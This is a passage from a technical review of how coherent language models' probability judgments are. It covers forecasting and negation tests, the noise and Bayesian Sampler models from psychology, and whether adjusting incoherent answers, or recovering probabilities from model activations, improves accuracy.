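Miscounting may have caused some of the contradictions, since supplying the counts helped. A model told to do the counting itself can make mistakes, and the instruction to apply judgment may lead it to adjust the counts differently in each session. A headline could also lead to inconsistent adjustments. News that a company has won a contract may reasonably change a forecast, but a model that sees the headline in 14 separate sessions has to change 14 probabilities by amounts that are consistent with each other.

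The effect of irrelevant remarks is harder to excuse. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes, including one about a phone battery at 70%, made the model significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admits to knowing little about forecasting but adds "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

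That last note came with every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose the model would give 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its complement without the note, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04. This small change puts the answers 0.02 from coherence, about ten times the model's average distance in the original test.

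When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one request, its answers were only about as incoherent as rounding would make them, so it can reconcile its answers when it sees the questions together. It may have worked out the four basic probabilities once and added them up for the other events, which answering one question at a time doesn't require.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little. Averaging can remove errors that vary between attempts, but 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five attempts, so averaging left any errors in them unchanged.

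### Two readouts of one model

The stock test used only stated probabilities. Li and colleagues compared two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B. They also put the same questions to Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text.

The questions concerned 160 items, each with three possible labels. The task in 100 of them was to decide whether one sentence makes another definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a medical study support the answer yes, the answer no or neither. For each label, Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" This produced 480 pairs of answers, and the probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

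| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of the two answers | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The two readouts of Qwen give errors that differ in direction as well as size. Qwen tends to reject both a statement and its negation when judged by its first-token probabilities, but leans toward accepting both when judged by the numbers it states. A researcher who used only one readout might take the pattern it showed for a fact about what Qwen believes.

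The first-token errors were largest for entailment. Qwen's average probabilities were 0.11 that this label applied and 0.42 that it didn't, which add up to 0.53 instead of 1. The word "not" doesn't seem to be the main problem, because Qwen's first-token probabilities were even lower when Li and colleagues asked the equivalent question of whether the label was one of the other two.

Jev was most coherent on negation and less coherent when three labels were involved. Its yes-or-no probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, because it gave about 0.38 to statements that are true a third of the time. When asked to choose among the labels, it always returned probabilities that added up to 1, but these differed by 0.09 on average from its yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels.

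Putting an item's questions together in one request almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence but did not reduce Jev's. Jev's average miss on negation was 0.064 whether the questions were asked together or separately.

### How confidence can pass for coherence

Jev may appear more coherent than Qwen only because it is more confident. Answers near 0 or 1 leave little room for small contradictions. If a model always gives at least 0.95 to one side of a question and at most 0.05 to the other, the two answers add up to within 0.05 of 1. The model can achieve this without finely judged probabilities, as long as it consistently favors the same side. If it gives both sides a probability near 1, however, the sum is off by almost 1.

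Qwen's stated answers fit this description. They took only eight different values, and 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95. Fewer of Qwen's sums than Jev's were off from 1 by more than 0.1, but those that were had much larger errors.

To control for confidence, Li and colleagues looked at the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave the positive statement probabilities within 0.10 of each other. Jev's average miss on these pairs was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. The gap of 0.229 was the same as in the full set, so greater confidence doesn't explain Jev's advantage.

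They also measured the misses in log-odds, and Jev still did better, but the size of its lead depended on how they limited extreme answers. The lead was 1.74 when they moved answers below 0.01 or above 0.99 to those limits, and 1.24 with limits of 0.05 and 0.95. They therefore trusted the comparison of matched pairs more.

Double negatives were another possible explanation for the misses. "The label is not contradiction" is confusing because "contradiction" already means that something is false, and the medical label "negative" has the same problem. Without these two labels, Jev's average miss fell slightly to 0.057. The miss for Qwen's first-token readout rose to 0.385, so double negatives had, if anything, made Qwen look more coherent.

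Matta and colleagues found a clearer case of high confidence making a model look coherent, in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They used questions that take two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Anyone who answers this correctly can also answer the easier question "Where was David Fincher born?", so confidence in the harder answer should never exceed confidence in the easier one. When the model rated its own answers, it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions. But it was almost always close to certain, and near-certainty about both questions satisfies the rule even if the model can't tell which is harder.

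Matta and colleagues then asked each question sixteen times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. This measure varies much more, and by it the model broke the rule on 31% of questions. Some of these violations may come from the method, since the spread of a model's answers need not match its confidence. Still, using only the model's ratings of its own answers would have revealed few violations.

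Those ratings failed a different check. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, its stated confidence in them should have added up to at most 1. On average, the total differed from 1 by about 5, as it would if the model were almost certain of each of six incompatible answers. Giving near-certain ratings therefore makes some coherence tests easy to pass, but it makes tests like this one easy to fail.

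*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found a similar problem with Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. The model's median arbitrage profit within a single question format was 0.0001, far below GPT-OSS-120B's average on stock returns, but almost all its answers were close to 0 or 1. When Dragonevskiy gave it the same statements as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English, bets between the two formats guaranteed an average profit of 0.064.

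The contradictions were concentrated in particular subjects. On bets involving negation or rewording, the median profit was zero for statements about capital cities, but 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for comparisons of river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5 for such bets. An overall median can hide these failures because the model passes so many of the other checks just by being confident.

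Some of the apparent contradictions in this project came from mistakes in reading the answers. In one discarded run, a letter labeling one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", so the software counted many answers as their opposites. The usual check, that most of the probability had gone to recognized answers, didn't detect the mistake. It was noticed only because the answers contradicted those in other formats.

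### Results from newer models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, which include the newest with published coherence scores. Among the seven are GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Potash kept only questions whose correct probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model couldn't score well just by being justifiably certain.

Each test concerned something that the model had to infer from records. In one example, three news sources reported on whether a textile plant would close, and their track records gave clues about how reliable each one was. The model gave a probability that the plant would close. In separate sessions, it also gave the probability that one source, the *Vigoum Gazette*, was careful, and the probability of closure if the *Gazette* was careful and if it was careless. The answers should satisfy

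P(close) = P(careful) × P(close | careful) + P(careless) × P(close | careless).

The correct probabilities in this example are 0.258 for careful and 0.742 for careless. The probability of closure is 0.114 in the careful case and 0.374 in the careless case, which makes it 0.307 overall. Coherence requires only that the model's direct answer match the one implied by its other answers.

The table shows the average residual in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. The last two columns cover problems that described the evidence only in words such as "usually". In the fault-diagnosis problems, the model had to identify which of three faults a machine had. In the linked-claim problems, it had to judge whether several connected claims were all true, using reports from sources of uncertain reliability.

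| Model | All problems | Fault diagnosis | Linked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The probability judgments of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than two percentage points from coherence on average. All seven models did well on the simplest check, whether the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, so tests of that kind are becoming less useful for comparing the best models. The ranking also depends on the choice of problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the more coherent models on fault diagnosis but the second least coherent on linked claims.

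Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used almost 17,000 and was less coherent. When Potash reworded a question, the version that led a model to reason for longer was no more likely to produce coherent answers.

Forecasts of real events can be far less consistent, even from a capable model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and tested it on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. For each question they added its negation and, where possible, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 researched and answered every question separately. Its probabilities in each set should have summed to 1, but the sums were off by about 0.22 for an event and its negation, and by about 0.47 for a full list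 of alternatives. These figures are root mean squares, which give large errors extra weight.

GPT-5.1's typical miss depended on where the questions came from. On questions from prediction markets, it was 0.28 for negations and 0.35 for full lists. On questions about data such as economic statistics and share prices, it was lower for negations, at 0.13, but higher for full lists, at 0.57.

Averaging repeated forecasts also helped GPT-5.1 more than it helped GPT-OSS-120B, at least with negation. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten separate forecasts of each event, GPT-5.1's squared error fell by 76% for negations but only 21% for full lists.

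### What a single score describes

A model can pass one test of coherence and fail another that seems just as basic, which makes models hard to rank on a single scale. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) asked GPT-5 which candidate would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. Its probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 1, but it sometimes gave two results together a higher probability than the less likely of the two. Claude Opus 4.6 never made that mistake on the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), but its probabilities moved the wrong way on 29% of items that tested whether they rose or fell steadily with the size of some factor.

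A model can follow a probability rule under one wording of a question and break it under another. *Are AI Decision Models Biased* (2026) tested Jev on a well-known problem that asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The first option must be at least as likely as the second. Jev chose the right answer all 500 times with the original wording and the wrong answer all 500 times with an edited version. A test that used only one version would have suggested that Jev either always follows this rule or never does.

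An incoherence score depends on the model, how its probabilities are read, the prompt and the set of events. Qwen3.8-27B scores 0.293 when measured by its first-token probabilities for one wording of negation on 160 items with three labels. With stated probabilities, it scores 0.122 on the same items. Neither score can be compared with GPT-OSS-120B's 0.002, which is a largest-change distance over 14 events about stocks.

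The ranking may hold only under the conditions tested, even when every model gets the same events, prompt and readout, as in the stock test. Andrews and Sarkar ran their prompt experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, so they don't know whether that model would still rank first if every model's prompt included a headline or a stranger's guess of 70%.

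## Separating random variation from lasting contradiction

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a candidate will win and 0.5 that she won't, so its answers add up to 1.1. The answers may be unstable, and the sum might be 0.95 if we asked again. The model may instead have coherent credences but distort them systematically when it reports them, for example by avoiding numbers near 0 and 1. Or its two judgments may really conflict, in which case it will give roughly the same answers however often we ask.

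Measured by the largest change, the incoherence distance is 0.05 in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Averaging repeated answers reduces instability but not the other two problems. We can reverse a regular distortion if we know its form. Conflicting judgments have to be reconciled, for example by coherence adjustment.

### How random errors become regular ones

Random errors on a scale that stops at 0 and 1 often don't cancel out over many answers. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) propose that people estimate an event's probability by counting how many of the episodes they remember include it, and that they misread a small share d of all the episodes they remember. Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 10 of them rainy, and d is 0.1. On average, she misses one of the rainy days and counts nine of the 90 dry days as rainy, so she counts 18 rainy days and estimates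 0.18 instead of 0.10.

If the error-free estimate would be P, the average estimate is

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

In this model, called probability theory plus noise, random error pulls every estimate toward 0.5 on average. The same person's average estimate for a dry day is 0.82 instead of 0.90. Her two average estimates still add up to 1, because the errors for an event and its negation are equal and opposite. With three or more exclusive events that cover every possibility, the errors no longer cancel, and the total exceeds 1. People's judgments show both patterns.

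Costello and Watts used this idea to test whether people follow the rules of probability, apart from random noise in their estimates. Probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to equal 0. Because the expression adds two estimates and subtracts two, the biases caused by noise should cancel on average. In two experiments, the average values of this and similar expressions were very close to what probability theory requires, even though the individual estimates were biased. If people relied on unrelated rules of thumb instead, there would be no obvious reason for the biases to cancel.

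Noise can also make people rate "A and B" as more probable than A. Suppose the error-free values are 0.12 for A and 0.10 for "A and B". If people misread 10% of episodes for A but 20% for the more complicated "A and B", their average estimates are 0.196 for A and 0.26 for "A and B", which reverses the correct order. A later version of the model assumes this extra noise for combined events, because equal noise can't explain why people make the mistake more than half the time.

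### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the pull toward 0.5 without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines N cases, and the event happens in S of them. Reporting S/N would be rash when N is small. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and hit it would conclude that she can't miss. She does better to combine the cases with a prior, which is an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before she considers any cases. For the priors in this model, the calculation amounts to adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't:

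answer = (S + β)/(N + 2β).

With β = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally plausible at the start, one hit in one throw gives an answer of 2/3. Zhu and colleagues estimated β from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" appear in a large collection of British texts. They got 0.27, which pulls answers less strongly toward 1/2.

If the underlying credence is P, then S is N × P on average, and the average answer is

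[N/(N + 2β)]P + β/(N + 2β).

This is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β), so the two models predict the same average answers for simple events. They also predict the same averages for combinations if their settings match.

We can now work out the residual that coherent credences would produce. Take P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), which should be 0. Let a and b be the credences for "A" and "B and not A", so the credence for "A or B" is a + b, and write k for N/(N + 2β). The average residual is

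[ka + d] + [kb + d] − [k(a + b) + d] = d = β/(N + 2β).

The credences are coherent, so they cancel, leaving a constant that the formula adds twice and subtracts once. With N = 10 and β = 1, the residual averages 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the events are. If the person considers no cases, she answers 0.5 to everything and the residual is 0.5, the largest average value this model allows.

The models do differ on conditional probabilities. In the noise model, a person judges how likely ice is on a frosty day by dividing one noisy count by another. In the Bayesian Sampler, the person estimates this like any other probability. Zhu and colleagues found that the Sampler predicted average answers better in two experiments, one of which asked about pairs of weather words such as "icy" and "frosty". Either model could better match the spread of individual answers, depending on how many cases the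 researchers assumed people consider.

### Coherent credences behind incoherent answers

Suppose a language model works like the Bayesian Sampler, with N = 10 and β = 1. It has credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in three candidates, one of whom must win. Its average answers add up to more than 1:

| | A wins | B wins | C wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
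| Average answer | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 1.083 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.639 | 0.222 | 0.139 | 1.000 |
| Distortion reversed | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

Coherence adjustment subtracts a third of the excess from each answer. The total squared distance from the credences falls from 0.0081 to 0.0057. It had to fall, because the proof about accuracy works for any coherent target, not only for outcomes. But the adjustment doesn't recover the credences. It replaces the pull toward 1/2 with a pull toward 1/3, which moves the answer for A further from 0.7.

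To recover the credences, we subtract 1/12 from each average answer and multiply the result by 12/10. This requires knowing d, which we can work out in this example because three answers of this kind add up to 1 + d on average. But a single set of answers gives a poor estimate of d. With only ten cases behind each answer, the total typically varies by about 0.18 from one attempt to the next, more than twice the excess we are trying to measure. And if the model's answers don't follow the Bayesian Sampler, this correction could make them worse.

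Distorted answers can also be coherent. If the credences for an event and its negation are 0.9 and 0.1, the average answers are 0.833 and 0.167. These sum to 1, so adjusting for coherence does not change them, although each differs from the true credence by 0.067.

The distortion can make a single set of answers more accurate. With N = 10 and β = 1, the expected squared distance between a single set of answers and the credences is 0.040. Without the imaginary cases, the answers would be coherent on average, but each would vary more, and the expected squared distance would be 0.046. Zhu and colleagues argue that people trade some coherence for accuracy in this way. If so, incoherence distance partly measures a side effect of a sensible method for estimating from few cases.

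### The first application to language models

Zhu and Griffiths first applied these models to language models in 2024. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The others were mostly political and economic, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The language models judged the probability of each event and of several combinations separately, and Zhu and Griffiths put the answers into eight expressions that should each equal 0.

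The residuals followed the human pattern. They were closest to 0 when an expression added and subtracted the same number of probabilities, larger when it added one more than it subtracted, and larger still when it added two more. The bigger model in each family had smaller residuals, but no model was coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this, since the variance of its answers is proportional to P(1 − P). But the result is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because answers that average 0.02 have little room to vary on a scale that starts at 0. The noise model can also predict this pattern if it assumes that people read only a sample of their memories.

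Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish between the two models. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds, because learning to predict the next word can be described as a form of Bayesian inference. That description assumes the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may be false for words in a text. They also assume the language model truthfully reports its underlying probability, so their argument can't show that it does.

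The same residuals could have a simpler explanation. If a model answered 0.5 to everything, expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms would come to 0, those with one extra added term to 0.5, and those with two extra to 1. Zhu and Griffiths note that the models' answers varied, which rules out one fixed number. But a model whose answers stay near 0.5 and depend little on the question would still show much the same pattern, so we can't tell from the residuals alone whether there are coherent credences underneath.

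### Newer models are less noisy than people

The comparison with people fits recent models less well. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) collected people's judgments about 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual, given an accident on the highway. The researchers asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, each question 30 times. The models' answers almost never varied as much as people's, and the models rarely gave probabilities near the middle of the scale. Raising the temperature didn't help, because the models often began to produce endless random text before their answers became as varied as people's.

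The human answers came from different people, who may have had different beliefs, so the comparison doesn't show how much one person's answers would vary. But both psychological models explain why people avoid extreme answers, so they don't fit well with the reasoning models' shortage of middling ones. If the reasoning models distort their credences, they don't seem to do so mainly by pulling them toward 0.5.

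Imannezhad and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors aren't due to noise. In their election study, the probabilities GPT-5 gave opposing candidates had sums that differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, but it rated two results happening together as more probable than one of them alone 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people. When GPT-5 made this mistake, its answer almost never exceeded the probabilities of both individual results, whereas people's answers did in over a third of cases. They think GPT-5 is better described by a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, in which judging one event changes how a person judges the next.

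The nearly perfect sums are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5 answered all six questions about single states first, with its seven most recent answers available, so it could always subtract the opposing candidate's probability from 100%. Its answers might have been noisier in separate sessions. Imannezhad and colleagues also caution that GPT-5 made too few errors to identify the mechanism confidently.

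### Asking the same question twice

Repeating each question is a direct way to measure random variation. Li and colleagues did this with the decision model Jev to calculate a noise floor, the residual that a perfectly coherent system would show if its answers varied as much as Jev's.

Suppose Jev gives 0.62 to a statement and 0.45 to its negation, then 0.60 and 0.44 on the second attempt. The sums are 1.07 and 1.04, which differ by 0.03. The difference between two noisy numbers varies √2 times as much as either number does, so Li and colleagues divide the 0.03 by √2, which gives about 0.021. The noise floor is the average of this figure over all the pairs.

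Random variation between identical requests explains little of the incoherence in either Jev or the first-token readout of Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, while its average miss on negation was 0.064. Averaging its two attempts reduced the miss only to 0.063. For the Qwen readout, the noise floor was 0.006, measured by repeating 20 items, and the miss on all the items was 0.293.

We can check whether the noise formula explains what is left. With three labels per item, coherent credences must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for its negation. Jev's answers for a single label averaged 0.380, which fits the formula if d is 0.14. With that value of d, the formula predicts an average of 0.62 for the negation.

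| Question | Coherent average | Formula with d = 0.14 | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.435 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.498 |

The formula predicts Jev's average for "Y or Z" almost exactly, but its prediction for "not X" is too low, although both describe the same event. So part of Jev's incoherence looks like a regular pull toward 0.5, and part depends on the word "not". The formula doesn't fit Qwen's first-token readout at all, because a pull toward 0.5 would raise the average for single labels above 1/3, and the actual average is well below 1/3. These are averages over many items, so even the close match for Jev on "Y or Z" doesn't prove that its credences about any one item are coherent.

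A noise floor measured by repeating identical requests also misses errors that are arbitrary but repeatable, such as those a model makes every time at a temperature of 0. A similar ambiguity arises with people. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) describes an experiment in which people combined several cues to predict the weather. Noise in their calculations, rather than in their perception or responses, explained almost all of their departures from the ideal answers, but repeatable errors in those calculations could also explain them.

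Slightly rewording a question can expose such errors, but Li and colleagues didn't do this. They note that in an earlier test, where Jev sorted texts by topic, negation caused no more inconsistency than paraphrasing did. In their own data, Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negation. Some of the apparent logical failure may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing.

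### Asking in three wordings

Potash measured sensitivity to phrasing in the tests where a model had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful. The residuals are again gaps in log-odds between the model's direct answer and the one its other answers imply. For 60 items, Potash worded every question three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

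Potash treats each residual as the sum of a lasting part, which is the same for all three wordings, and a random part, which changes with the wording and averages zero. Averaging the three residuals leaves a third of the random variance, which has to be subtracted:

(persistent part)² = average of (mean residual)² − (rewording variance)/3.

The averages cover all questions asked in three wordings, and if the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero. Suppose every question gave residuals of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.09, so the persistent part is the square root of 0.2² − 0.09/3, which is 0.1. If the residuals were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the mean would be the same, but the persistent part would be 0.19 because the residuals vary less.

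GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average residual of 0.26, or about 6.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. Rewording changed their residuals by similar amounts, but the persistent parts of those residuals differed greatly. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Average residual | Rewording noise | Persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 [0.06, 0.11] | 0.16 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] |
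| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 [0.07, 0.17] | 0.34 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 [0.10, 0.21] | 0.30 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 [0.15, 0.27] | 0.51 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 [0.19, 0.34] | 0.50 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 [0.20, 0.33] | 0.53 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 [0.27, 0.49] | 0.64 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] |

If these estimates are right, averaging over many wordings would remove most of GLM's incoherence but much less of Gemini's. With ten wordings, the root-mean-square residual would fall from 0.54 to 0.20 for GLM and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Gemini. But the intervals for their persistent parts overlap from 0.10 to 0.25, so the data, which cover only 83 sets of questions, don't establish that the two models differ. They do show that Gemini has some persistent incoherence, since its interval excludes zero, while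 GLM may have none.

DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its average residual because it is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large values, and DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently incoherent on a few. Each column is therefore best used to compare models with each other.

Potash asked each question only once in each wording, so the rewording noise combines random variation between identical requests with real sensitivity to phrasing. The three wordings are also very similar, so a residual that remains across them might disappear if someone described the evidence differently.

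### What remains after the noise

A persistent residual could still come from a regular distortion, the simplest being a constant shift that pushes every residual in the same direction. Gemini's direct answers were on average 0.11 lower than its implied ones, but removing that shift would reduce the persistent part of its residuals only from 0.28 to 0.26. The rest differs from item to item. A constant shift also accounts for little of the persistent part in most of the other models, so Potash concludes that a fixed correction can't remove it.

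A pull toward 0.5 changes extreme probabilities more than middling ones, so it isn't a constant shift. In the plant closure example, the correct probabilities are 0.258 that the source is careful, 0.114 for closure if it is and 0.374 if it isn't. If a model had these credences and reported them with d at 1/12, its direct answer would be 0.339 and its other answers would imply 0.330. This residual of 0.04 in log-odds would remain however many times the questions were reworded, even though the credences are coherent. But it is much smaller than Gemini's persistent part and in the opposite direction from Gemini's average shift, so this distortion alone probably doesn't explain Gemini's answers.

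Sometimes the individual answers show why a model is incoherent. In one of Potash's items, a factory had charged 300 batteries either slowly or quickly, and the models were asked how likely a battery was to keep most of its capacity if charged slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek correctly gave the share of batteries from each line and the success rate of slow charging on each, which together imply 0.605. But when asked directly, it answered a different question and gave 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. Most of those came from the line where slow charging worked better, so the figure is too high for a battery picked at random. GLM also had everything it needed for the right answer, but made the same mistake about fast charging.

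## Whether adjusted estimates from language models are more accurate

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, for the probabilities of complementary dice events. For example, one question might ask how likely a six-sided die is to land on 5, and a separate question how likely it is to land on any other number. On 480 test pairs, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.137 on average. Dividing each answer by that sum made the pairs coherent but raised the mean squared error from 0.093 to 0.101. This seems to conflict with the fact that moving a set of answers to the nearest coherent set always lowers its total squared error, which implies that coherence adjustment should make a language model's probabilities more accurate.

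These errors are measured against the true probabilities, which are known for dice, rather than against outcomes. The guarantee should still apply, because the true probabilities are coherent. The increase on the test pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.09). But the error also rose on a larger set of 1,728 pairs, from 0.060 to 0.065, and chance is a less likely explanation there (p = 0.01).

### Dividing by the sum

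Dividing by the sum doesn't usually give the nearest coherent set of probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover this correction. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its opposite, and the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the sum changes the estimates to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises their total squared error from 0.04 to 0.045.

| | Event | Opposite | Total squared error |
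|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| Divided by their sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Nearest coherent pair | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The answers add up to 1.2, so the adjustment must remove 0.2. Projection subtracts 0.1 from each answer, while division subtracts 0.15 from the larger answer and 0.05 from the smaller one. In this example, the larger answer was the correct one.

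If a model gives probability x to an event and y to its opposite, projection changes the event's probability to (x + 1 − y)/2, the average of the model's direct answer and the one implied by its answer for the opposite. Division gives x/(x + y), which can be very different when both answers are small. For example, if the model gives 0.02 to an event and 0 to its opposite, division returns 1 and 0, while projection returns 0.51 and 0.49, which seems reasonable when both original probabilities are so low.

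If both answers in a pair are 0, they can't be divided by their sum. This probably happened in the dice experiment, because after division the sums of the test pairs still differed from 1 by 0.0021 on average, and a single pair of zeros among 480 would add that much to the average.

Projecting a pair of answers onto the nearest coherent pair lowers the pair's total squared error by exactly half the squared residual, or a quarter per answer. The average residual and confidence interval that Zhu and colleagues report for Gemma imply an average squared residual of about 0.057. Projection would therefore have lowered Gemma's mean squared error from 0.093 to about 0.078, a reduction of roughly 15%.

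Dividing both answers by their sum is also guaranteed to improve incoherent answers, but under a penalty other than squared error. It gives the nearest coherent pair under a version of KL divergence that allows lists with any total. The matching penalty is −ln of the answer for the outcome that occurred, plus the sum of both answers. In the example, this penalty falls by 0.018 whether or not the event happens.

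Division can also beat projection on squared error if a model inflates all its answers by the same factor. If the true probabilities in the example had been 0.75 and 0.25, division would have recovered them exactly. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* relies on a similar idea. It proposes that language models are suggestible, meaning that they tend to accept a claim they know little about simply because someone has put it to them. The method has the model invent rival answers to a question and rate its confidence in each one separately, then divides its confidence in the original answer by the sum of its confidences in all the answers. A model that gives 0.8 to its own answer and 0.6 to each of two rivals would end up at 0.4. This may well improve calibration, but whether it does depends on what kind of errors the model makes, whereas the guarantee for projection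 holds for any errors.

### Coherent probabilities from inside the model

Zhu and colleagues were mainly interested in getting coherent probabilities from Gemma's activations instead of its stated answers. They recorded the activations in the last layer at the final token of each question, before Gemma had answered. They then trained one small network to compress each list of activations into ten numbers, and another to rebuild the list from those ten.

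A second training step applies the probability rule. It flips the sign of the first of the ten numbers, keeps the other nine unchanged, and trains the second network to produce the activations for the opposite question. A question and its opposite involve the same dice, so the nine unchanged numbers can describe the dice while the first represents what distinguishes the event from its opposite. Zhu and colleagues interpret the first number as log-odds, because flipping the sign of the log-odds changes a probability p to 1 − p. The training uses neither the true probabilities nor the ones Gemma stated.

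| Source of the probabilities, test pairs | Average miss from 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated, divided by the sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Stated, nearest coherent pair (estimate) | 0 | about 0.078 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flipping step | 0.346 | 0.114 |
| Probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | 0.465 |
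| Both questions together, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.07 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but they weren't more accurate. Their error was slightly higher, which could be due to chance. The result was similar for Meta's Llama-3.1-8b on the questions used for training. Its average miss fell from 0.24 to 0.07, but its squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models have a hidden ability to make more accurate probability judgments than they state. These results support the claim that more coherent probabilities can be built from the activations, but not that those probabilities are more accurate.

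The coherence is also weak evidence that the method found something real, since the method was trained to produce it. Better evidence is that the recovered probabilities had a correlation of 0.73 with the true ones, about the same as Gemma's stated answers. However, the sign-flipping rule can't determine which sign means "likely", because swapping the two satisfies the rule equally well. When Zhu and colleagues applied the method to layer 25 of Gemma's 42 layers, the recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.76 with the true ones, so they were informative but reversed. A user would need at least a few questions with known answers to notice the reversal.

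Learning from known answers can also fail to generalize. The probe trained on the true probabilities was almost perfect on its training questions but useless on new combinations of dice.

The lowest error came from asking Gemma about both events in one request and letting it reason before it answered. This changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from seeing the questions together. Dice probabilities can be calculated, and reasoning gives a model the chance to do so. Simple projection of the separate answers would probably have achieved more than half of the improvement without querying the model again.

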